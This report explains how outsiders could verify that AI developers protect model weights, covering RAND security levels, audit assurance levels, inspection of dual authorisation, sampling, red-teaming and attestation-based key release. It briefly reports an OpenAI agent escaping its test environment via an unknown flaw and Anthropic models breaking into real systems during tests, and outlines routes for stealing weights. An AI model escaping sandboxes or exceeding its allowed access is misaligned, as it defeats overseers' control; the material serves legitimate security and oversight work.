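# Verifying the Security of AI Model Weights Without Disclosing Them, and What Nuclear Inspections Teach

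## What has to be shown, and what has to stay secret

Verifying the security of AI model weights means confirming, from outside an AI company, that the company protects its models from theft, without seeing the models or learning enough to steal them. Work on this problem draws on computer security and on arms control, whose inspectors have long had to check claims about objects that the owners will not show them. The problem became a practical one in 2023, when Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers began to publish policies that base the protection a model should get on its capabilities. So far, outsiders have had few ways to check whether developers keep these promises.

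### What a thief takes

A trained AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its data well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three-quarters of a word. A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the numbers fill. RAND thought that an attacker might work out the architecture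 from the structure of the stolen file.

Once someone copies a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how they are used, because usage monitoring and account bans work only on the developer's own servers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever holds the file can run the model, retrain it and profit from it without doing any research of their own. The developer also can't take the file back, since the thief can duplicate it and hide the duplicates or pass them on. By RAND's count, one and perhaps two models that were near the front of the field at the time had already leaked. RAND cited press reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

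Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a milder loss than theft of its weights. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access when the story ran, but the model was on servers from which Anthropic could shut them out. Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens out of American models since at least late 2024. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, but it produces only an imitation and works through ordinary queries, so even perfect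 security around the weights would not prevent it.

### Who wants assurance

Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo gives two reasons to expect them to spend too little on security. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, if a company spends heavily on security and its rivals do not, it loses ground to them. Nevo's example was Google DeepMind, whose published plan at the time promised only enough security to stop opportunistic professionals, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff could still have breached that security.

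Others bear the rest of the risk. A customer that hands over confidential data to tune a model is exposed to the developer's security weaknesses. An insurer that covers theft has to price that risk, and a regulator that relies on a developer's safety policy needs to know whether the company follows it. Rival developers would each find it easier to pay for security if they could see the others paying too, but they are especially reluctant to let each other inspect their facilities.

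Other states have the most demanding reason to verify that weights are secure, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Suppose two governments agree to limit what advanced AI may do. If existing models are dangerous, limits on training new ones will not be enough, so the agreement must also cover inference, the running of a finished model. Monitoring inference works only if the monitors know about every running copy, and a small model can run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest confining the weights to a few known data centres from training onward and watching those sites closely. This requires very strong security, including against insiders, and the other party must be able to verify it. Scher and Thiergart add that this approach may be the only chance to monitor inference at all.

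The working example is an agreement between the United States and China, which shows the difficulty better than any domestic case. Each government would want proof that the other's weights cannot leak, but each is also among the most likely to steal the other's, so the evidence has to convince a party that would exploit any weakness it found.

### Security levels and the attacker behind each

Calling model weights secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to get at weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of operation a system could plausibly stop. The table lists the resources RAND assigned to each kind of operation.

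| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
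| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state behind them | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's definitions are more hedged at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but split over the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

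The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, has since tried to turn the top level into a standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) keep RAND's description of the attacker, with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, years to work, and infrastructure that a state has built over decades. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, because a model that can do that would justify a state's best effort to steal it. Besides weights, their list of critical assets includes research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use for distillation. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, starting with a network that has no outside connection,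 so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

Today's leading developers are a long way from that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* story of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies "at or just below" level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the same story as placing both below it. The difference matters because protection against insiders begins at level 3, but readers outside the companies cannot settle it when they have only anonymous sources and newspaper paraphrase to rely on.

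### A control exists, it works, nothing has gone missing

A developer that calls its weights secure may mean that a particular control exists, such as a device on the data centre's outgoing line that caps how much data can leave. It may instead mean that its controls would defeat a specified attacker, or that nobody has taken the weights. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

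An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a control exists by finding the device on the line and reading its settings. RAND's lists of measures for each level, from multifactor login at SL1 to eight independent layers of security at SL5, are easy to use as checklists, but RAND warned against this and wrote that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Capping the outgoing line, however much is spent on it, does not close other paths to the weights, such as a forgotten second copy on a weaker server or a technician who walks out with a disk.

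Whether the controls would defeat a given attacker is a matter of judgement, and they have usually not been tested against the strongest attackers. The best evidence comes from red teams, groups that a developer hires to attack it. A commercial red team is a poor substitute for a thousand state-backed specialists, so Nevo wants the American intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

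Repeated attempts make the judgement harder still. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND noted that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that stops 99 per cent of attempts therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of losing its weights over a hundred attempts. RAND attributes more than a hundred operations of the SL4 kind a year to the top cyber powers, though these are spread over many targets.

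The claim that no theft has occurred is the one most people care about, and it has the weakest evidence. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. RAND observed that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of a known theft is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 per cent chance that somebody stole the weights last year, and a one-in-five chance that the developer would have noticed a theft. If the developer noticed nothing, the chance that the weights were stolen falls only to about 8 per cent.

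The claims also cover different periods. A security level describes how hard the next theft would be, but it doesn't show whether the weights have already been stolen. A developer may install excellent controls a month after a thief has copied the weights, and a careless developer may have avoided theft by luck.

### The weights, the know-how and the security plan

To support any of these claims a developer has to let somebody learn something, and it has three separate secrets to lose.

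The weights are the easiest of the three to keep secret from an inspector. They fill terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise, and an inspector can examine the locks, logs and cables around them without reading the weights themselves.

Code, architecture and training methods are harder to hide from a visitor. RAND remarked that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head. An inspector could do the same. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes of attack, including glancing at a screen over someone's shoulder, to RAND's earlier catalogue specifically because people can communicate ideas.

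Such know-how may also stay valuable for longer than the weights, because a thief with the necessary chips and engineers can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one model. An inspection that kept the weights safe could still reveal this know-how.

The remaining secret is the security plan. RAND's SL4 measures include treating sensitive details of the weight security system as secrets, since a full list of a site's defences would show a thief what is missing. But nobody can judge whether defences would hold without knowing what they are, and RAND's SL3 measures give the red team access to the system's design and code. A verifier who only wants to know that a control exists can perhaps do without most of the plan, but one who wants to know whether it would stop a state has to ask for the plan, which is also the document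 that a state's hackers would most like to read.

### Safeguards and security

Arms control offers precedents for this dilemma. The nuclear ones come up most often, and they fall into two categories that are easy to confuse.

Nuclear safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a state has not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Nuclear security is the protection of material and sites from theft and sabotage, and each state is responsible for its own. States keep the details of their nuclear security secret, and the IAEA advises on them only when invited.

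Most proposals for checking AI across borders cite nuclear safeguards, and for some purposes the comparison is apt. Scher and Thiergart describe something close to safeguards when they propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay where they are. But a claim that weights are safe from theft corresponds to nuclear security. The developer is in the plant operator's position, the danger comes from thieves, and the verifier wants to know how well the weights are protected. The nuclear world has far less experience with outside checks of security than with safeguards inspections.

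An agreement between states makes the distinction less clear again. A government that has promised to keep its weights in three data centres might secretly copy them to a fourth, so its rival would need both kinds of assurance from the same site, against copying by the host and against theft by others. The host runs the defences, so it is also the insider best placed to get around them.

There are four main views on how to supply this assurance. The most familiar is that trusted inspectors should examine the security on site, under agreed limits. The second is that chips should produce cryptographically signed evidence about what they run, so that nobody has to read the code. The third is that a verifier should believe only what it can limit or measure from outside, such as the amount of data that can leave a building. The fourth is that verification on the nuclear model may not suit weights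 at all, because anyone who gets access to them can copy them.

Specialists have not settled on one approach. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security most needs. Hardware that shields weights while a model runs came fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights eighth. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and they disclose that they stand to gain if the recommendations are adopted.

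## The view that trusted inspectors should examine the security

Supporters of inspection point out that almost everything protecting a model's weights lies outside the weight file. An inspector can read the firewall settings, follow the cables out of the building, look up how the company vetted an engineer and watch a guard check badges without opening the file. Companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under agreed terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to examine AI companies under similar arrangements, with deep access to private information and a duty to publish their conclusions but not the secrets behind them. The auditors might work on the company's premises, using laptops the company issues and monitors, and divide the most sensitive material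 so that no one person holds all of it.

People can also follow a problem into places that nobody planned to check. A sensor monitors only the machine it is attached to, and an audit with a narrow scope is limited in the same way. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that guards its public service well but leaves its weight storage or internal code far more exposed. Another may have sent a customised copy of its weights to a customer's data centre. An auditor who looked only at the main product could judge it correctly and still miss these risks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and the way it assigns responsibility.

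Many failures at AI companies are ordinary mistakes that an inspector could catch. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes how three Anthropic models broke into real systems during security tests, after a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. Nobody stole any weights, but checking the test network's connections beforehand could have exposed the error. The incident also complicates the argument for inspection, because the misunderstanding involved an outside evaluator.

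In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list visits to data centres and developers among ten ways to check whether states are complying. Inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. The visits are meant to detect secret training runs and secret data centres rather than poor security, though one visit could cover both. The paper also notes that the host state must consent to such visits and may refuse them as too intrusive.

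### Four levels of assurance

An inspection proves less the more the inspectors have to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much confidence an auditor's finding deserves, whereas RAND's security levels measure the strength of the defences. An AAL-4 audit could therefore establish almost beyond doubt that a company's security is poor. The table summarises how Brundage and colleagues describe each level, with costs that they call very uncertain.

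| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system through its ordinary interface, selected documents, written statements, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
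| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence; basic failures of security controls; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Anything outside the sample; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; serious gaps; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips; collusion among several parties |
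| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Wholly new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor can conclude little more than that a brief review found nothing alarming. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could conclude, for example, that staff followed the weight-access policy in the departments examined. That conclusion still depends on the sampled areas being typical and the company not actively deceiving anyone. A customer or an insurer might reasonably accept this, because a company that lies to its auditor risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

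When the stakes are very high, a rival government could not rely even on AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues say that level would not be enough for somebody who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat. They designed AAL-4 for such sceptics and give US-China cooperation as an example of where it may be needed.

In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable in the first half of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain.

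The main obstacle to the top two levels, AAL-3 and above, is that an auditor has to know the company has left out nothing important. Even a very small act can matter a great deal, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of somebody carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To make such omissions harder, they suggest paying whistleblowers and accounting for how the company uses its computing power.

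Secrecy makes completeness harder to reach, because the details that would convince an auditor are often the ones the company most needs to protect. Vetting auditors closely and dividing the secrets among them would help, but this takes a lot of labour and does not scale well. Even a complete examination goes out of date when the system next changes, so the higher levels also need continuous monitoring, and the tools for that are still immature. At AAL-4 the plan includes signed evidence from chips and tamper-evident logs, so the most ambitious version of human inspection already depends on trusted hardware.

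### Inspecting one control

Auditors also need a checklist to audit against. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues can serve as one for the strongest level of protection, because they wrote it as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency. Organisations with high security needs commonly use the catalogue already, so an experienced auditor only has to learn the additions.

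An inspector can see much of what is new without going near the weights. The draft calls for entrance lobbies that stop one person from slipping in behind another, shielded equipment racks, and two encryption devices from different suppliers on the lines between separate sites. It confines systems with direct access to the weights to weight enclaves, isolated parts of a data centre that run only code the company has tested and signed. It also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step.

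The checklist is far from complete, since this first version leaves most ordinary controls to other standards. Some items also have no clear threshold for passing. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, so an inspector could confirm that vetting took place without knowing whether it was sufficient.

One item in the draft is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve any critical operation on a protected model. An inspector might want to know whether a single engineer could export a copy of the weights.

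The inspector first reads the written rule, which should state which operations need two people, who may approve them, who can change the list of approvers and what happens in an emergency. If the rule covers exports but not backups, the inspector can find that gap from the document alone. The inspector then compares the list of approvers with the vetting records. The draft calls for verified interviews with both the employee and their references for its top two tiers.

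Inspectors then separately interview an engineer who requests exports, a colleague who approves them and the administrator who runs the approval system, asking each to describe the most recent request. A good question is what happens when the second approver can't be reached at three in the morning. If the engineer answers that the team keeps a shared password for such nights, one person can act alone even if the policy forbids it.

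For the live test, the company places a dummy file under the same protection as the weights. An engineer tries to export it with one approval, and the system should refuse. The engineer then tries to approve the request from their own second account. Finally, an administrator tries, alone, to lower the number of required approvals from two to one. Many inspectors would skip this last attempt, but if it succeeds, one person can override the two-person rule.

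The test covers a single day, so the inspector also draws a random sample of past exports from the log and checks that two different people approved each one before the transfer began. An export that bypassed the approval system would not appear in the log, so the inspector also checks that each large transfer out of the enclave in the network's own records has a matching approval.

The finding might read: "All 60 sampled exports from March to August had two valid approvals, and a single engineer could not export a test file. Emergency access bypasses the rule." Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to include its scope, exclusions, level of assurance and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company's board would read the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

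This finding is useful but quite narrow. It supports the claim that a control exists and has worked as intended, apart from the emergency route. Two engineers acting together could still export the weights, and a hacker could copy them from memory without issuing an export command. The inspector would have to examine those routes separately.

### Sampling from a list the developer wrote

No inspector can examine every machine, and random sampling does better than most people expect. Suppose a developer lists 400 servers that handle weights, that 20 of them have a dangerous setting, and that the inspector picks 60 at random. That leaves 340 servers unchecked. The chance that the first faulty server is among them is 340/400. If it is, the chance for the second is 339/399, and so on down to 321/381 for the twentieth. The inspector misses all 20 only if every one of them escapes:

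340/400 × 339/399 × … × 321/381 ≈ 0.036

So a check of 15 per cent of the servers finds at least one faulty machine about 96 per cent of the time.

The figure depends heavily on how common the fault is. If five servers are faulty, the same check has a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one, and if only one is faulty, the chance drops to 15 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single faulty server, the inspector would have to check 380 of the 400. Sampling is good at detecting sloppy habits, which leave traces on many machines, but bad at detecting rare faults, even though a thief may need only one.

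All these figures also depend on the list being complete. If the developer leaves the 20 faulty servers off it, the inspector draws 60 machines from 380 sound ones and is certain to find nothing wrong. This can happen without dishonesty, since a server left over from an old experiment may be both missing from the inventory and running outdated software because people forgot about it.

The inspector can also test the list by picking servers in the building and checking that they appear on it, just as warehouse auditors also pick items from the shelves and look for them in the books. Purchase records, power use and a network scan provide further checks. The completeness problem remains, because none of these methods will find a machine in a building that the developer has not mentioned.

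The inspector must also choose the sample, after the developer has handed over the list and too late for anyone to repair the chosen machines. If the developer's staff choose the 60 servers, or learn of the selection a week ahead, the calculation no longer applies.

### Attacking the defences

Checking controls one at a time shows little about how well they work together against a determined attacker, so companies hire people to attack them. In a penetration test, hired hackers search an agreed set of systems for weaknesses and report what they find. In a red-team exercise, the team has a goal, such as getting a dummy weight file out of the building, and may use any method the rules allow, including tricking staff. Most of the defenders usually don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack. In a joint exercise, often called purple-teaming, the attackers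 announce each step and the defenders check whether their alarms went off.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, which proves that a way in exists. Defences that a given team would beat 30 per cent of the time still have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving five independent exercises in a row. A company with five clean reports may therefore have quite poor security.

Testing becomes impractical at high levels of security. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system stops at least 99 per cent of attempts, a company would need about 300 independent attacks, all of which failed. No company commissions 300 full red-team exercises. Even if one did, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the red team.

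This gap in skill is the main argument for government-led testing. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority, after a shared library of security guidance. The specifications would match each exercise to the attacker that a company faces. Gekker and colleagues also argue that developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone, and they want governments to share classified intelligence about those threats. A red team can imitate a state's methods only if it knows them, and intelligence agencies know far more about them than commercial firms do.

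The security firm Irregular has a commercial interest in the paper that includes red-teaming, so RAND told the peer reviewers about this interest and asked them to look for signs that it had influenced the method or the recommendations.

Government testers would also convince only some audiences. If an American agency reported that it found no problems at an American company, an American insurer might be reassured, but the Chinese government would have no reason to believe the report. The company also might not learn everything the testers found, because an agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and use it in its own operations.

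Governments already test AI models, with the developers' consent. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 every major American developer had joined a voluntary programme at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 assessments. These tests examine what a model can do, not how easily someone could steal it. Developers can also stop consenting. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that neither company would give its new models to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

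AI models that can hack make it harder to say what counts as adequate security, because a defence that has held against human attackers may not hold against them. Axios reported that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 after finding a previously unknown flaw in it.

RAND's security levels grade attackers partly by their budgets. Suppose an AI agent could carry out for $150 an intrusion that used to take a skilled team. An attacker with a given budget would then be much more capable than one with the same budget was when RAND drew up the scale in 2024. An inspector who calls a defence adequate therefore has to say which attack tools and what date that judgment covers.

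Attacks that cheap would help the tester too. At $150 each, 300 attempts would cost $45,000, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. But the same model may overlook the same weakness every time, so its 300 failures would be weaker evidence of security than 300 independent ones.

### Box-ticking, fees and stale findings

Critics of inspection say that companies will learn to satisfy the inspector instead of preventing theft. Brundage and colleagues take this seriously and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure start to aim at the measure itself. Developers will spend their money on whatever the standard lists if it is rigid, and can look for a lenient auditor if it is loose.

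Supporters of this view propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose the methods. A public oversight body would then inspect the auditors, sometimes by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. This body would be modelled on the board that has supervised American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. The proposal would probably improve ordinary audits, but it would help less in the hardest case, when a company deliberately deceives its auditors. Supporters acknowledge that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

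No one has decided who would run such a system. RAND has outlined three compliance models: a government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, a government programme could authorise developers for federal use, or an industry consortium could certify its members. A fourth model would leave companies to regulate themselves, with more government help.

Money is a harder problem to solve. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client supplies more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that limit. A regulator could pay instead, or all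 developers could pay into a common fund. Insurers could also pay, and they have a financial reason to want accurate results. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one.

Anthropic's own arrangement shows the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside it, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The company deserves some credit for stating the problem openly, but the conflict of interest remains.

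Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and software. They want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. They would check faster-changing things more often, with a deep review of the general state of security once or twice a year, a new review after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change at any moment.

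For dual authorisation, the inspector's finding should lapse as soon as somebody edits the approval rule, and the system should alert the inspector, because an administrator can switch the rule off in a minute, copy the weights and switch it on again before the next visit. Another solution is to station inspectors on site with the access of an ordinary employee, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and large banks. Resident inspectors see more, but they also grow friendly with the staff they watch and learn more of the company's secrets.

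### What outsiders have assessed so far

Developers already buy ordinary security audits. Some leading developers have obtained SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm examines a service company's controls. Another common check is certification to ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. Both practices are mature, but checks on how well a company protects model weights are far less developed, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a developer can hold a certificate with little outside scrutiny of its weight security.

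The new outside evaluations in 2026 are mostly about models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR will publish the results of its own risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile with paying them. The announcement covers models and safety practices in general, with no promise of a verdict on weight security.

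In September, OpenAI set out rules for outside auditors and said it would let them take part in investigations of AI failures, according to Darth Sahara's story for the Russian news site iXBT, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Access to incident investigations could also help weight security, because an incident is one of the few times outsiders can see how well a company's defences work under a real attack.

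The only recent outside ratings on RAND's scale became public through the *Financial Times* story of 4 December. Anthropic disputed them, and Faisal reports its objection that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. A developer can always make this objection to an outside review, but it can't so easily dismiss its own documents. In an August risk report, Anthropic had said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that its current safeguards were not intended to cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer met that standard. The clearest public statement about the security of a developer's weights therefore came from the developer itself, and readers have more reason to believe its admission of weakness than they would a reassurance.

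## The view that hardware and cryptography should supply the evidence

After an inspection, the verifier still has to trust the staff who listed the servers and the inspectors who reported what they saw. Supporters of technical evidence want the computers that handle the weights to produce proof that a sceptic abroad can check. Many processors can already run a program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner and its other software can't read. The processor can also sign a statement about which program is running there, which is called remote attestation. Engineers call the combination confidential computing.

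Attestation has advantages over inspection visits. Inspectors see a sample of the servers on the day they visit, but every server can attest each time it starts. If a system releases the decryption key only after receiving a valid statement, a machine with the wrong software never gets the key, so attestation enforces a control as well as showing that it exists. And because the statement contains fingerprints of the software instead of the software itself, the verifier gains very little know-how.

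Ordinary encryption can also protect weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and only the hardware can protect them at that point. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), notes that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for AI models. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. Gekker and colleagues argue that many security measures put the company that pays for them at a commercial disadvantage, but that a measure outsiders can verify lets a company make a credible promise, which its rivals may feel they have to match.

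### One weight file on its way to a chip

A model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A developer who wants to run such a model in a rented data centre without letting the operator copy it could roughly follow the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

The developer first encrypts the file with a random key and puts the result in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies it from there gets 810 gigabytes of unreadable data. The developer gives the key to a key broker, a program that releases it only to machines that satisfy a written policy.

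The evidence begins with a private signing key that the manufacturer gives each chip at the factory. Even the chip's buyer should be unable to read this key. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check whether a signature came from one of its chips.

When the server starts, it measures its own software. Measuring means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. Before each program runs, the machine hashes it and mixes the result into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

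new value = H(old value ‖ H(program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. If someone has substituted an altered driver, the final value will be wrong, and no later program can correct it.

The server then requests the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before. Without the challenge, an attacker could record a good report and replay it later from a machine running spyware. Inside its protected environment, the serving program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and the temporary public key.

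The broker checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it, that the signature is valid and that the challenge is the one it sent. It also compares the measurements with a list of approved values. The broker sends the server the file's key only if every check passes, and it first encrypts that key with the temporary public key. Only the environment that produced the report holds the matching private key, so somebody who relays the messages can't decrypt the file's key.

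The server now loads the encrypted file and decrypts it in protected memory. The heavy arithmetic happens on separate AI chips, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 has its own protected mode, in which the main processor encrypts the weights again and the H100 decrypts them in its private memory. In a stricter design, the AI chip itself attests to the broker and receives the key directly, while the main processor only forwards data it can't read.

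Deciding what to measure can be hard. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem the company found while building such a system. Two different programs on one server produced identical reports because the chip measured only what loaded when the virtual machine started, so any program on an approved server could have fetched another program's key. The company had to give each program its own identity. Now even the right program receives the encrypted file but no key if it is started with the wrong settings.

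### What the verifier learns

An outside verifier could run the broker, or send its own challenge and read the signed report. The table lists what the verifier would learn from each part of the evidence.

| Evidence | What the verifier learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate | A genuine chip of a known type holds the signing key, and the maker has not revoked it | Where the chip is, and whether somebody has extracted its key |
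| Measurements | The machine started with exactly the approved software and settings | Whether that software is safe |
| Challenge | The chip signed the report after the verifier asked | What the machine ran last week |
| Temporary public key | Only the measured environment can open the file's key | What that environment does with the weights |
| Hash of the weight file, if the program reports it | Which file the machine loaded | How many other copies exist |
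| Broker's log | When the broker released the key, and to which machines | Whether anyone got the key some other way |

The verifier sees nothing of the weights, architecture or training method, a level of confidentiality that no inspector walking through the building could match. But the verifier still needs to know what the approved software does and who else could obtain the key.

A program's fingerprint means little until somebody has read the program. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of the confidential-computing company OPAQUE points out that if approved software contains a function for exporting weights, attestation will not remove it. But letting outsiders read the program could expose the developer's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have a good solution, which is to make the protected program a generic loader that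 reads an encrypted architecture and encrypted weights and then runs them. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so the developer can let everyone read its source code.

Readers of the source code must also be sure that the machine runs a program compiled faithfully from it, since an attacker who controls the build computer could add a leak that isn't in the source. A reproducible build allows this check because the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. The verifier compiles the source independently and compares the resulting file's fingerprint with that of the program on the machine.

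Leading developers may not be willing to publish the software they actually use. Gekker and colleagues say companies want to protect their know-how for running large models at scale, and much of it is in the serving code. If a developer keeps this code private, a trusted auditor has to read it, so the verifier again relies on an inspector.

Who controls the key matters even more. In most commercial designs the developer runs the key broker, which suits a developer that distrusts its cloud provider but does little for a verifier that distrusts the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker with a stolen administrator account could edit the broker's policy and decrypt the weights. The developer's own administrators could make the same edit.

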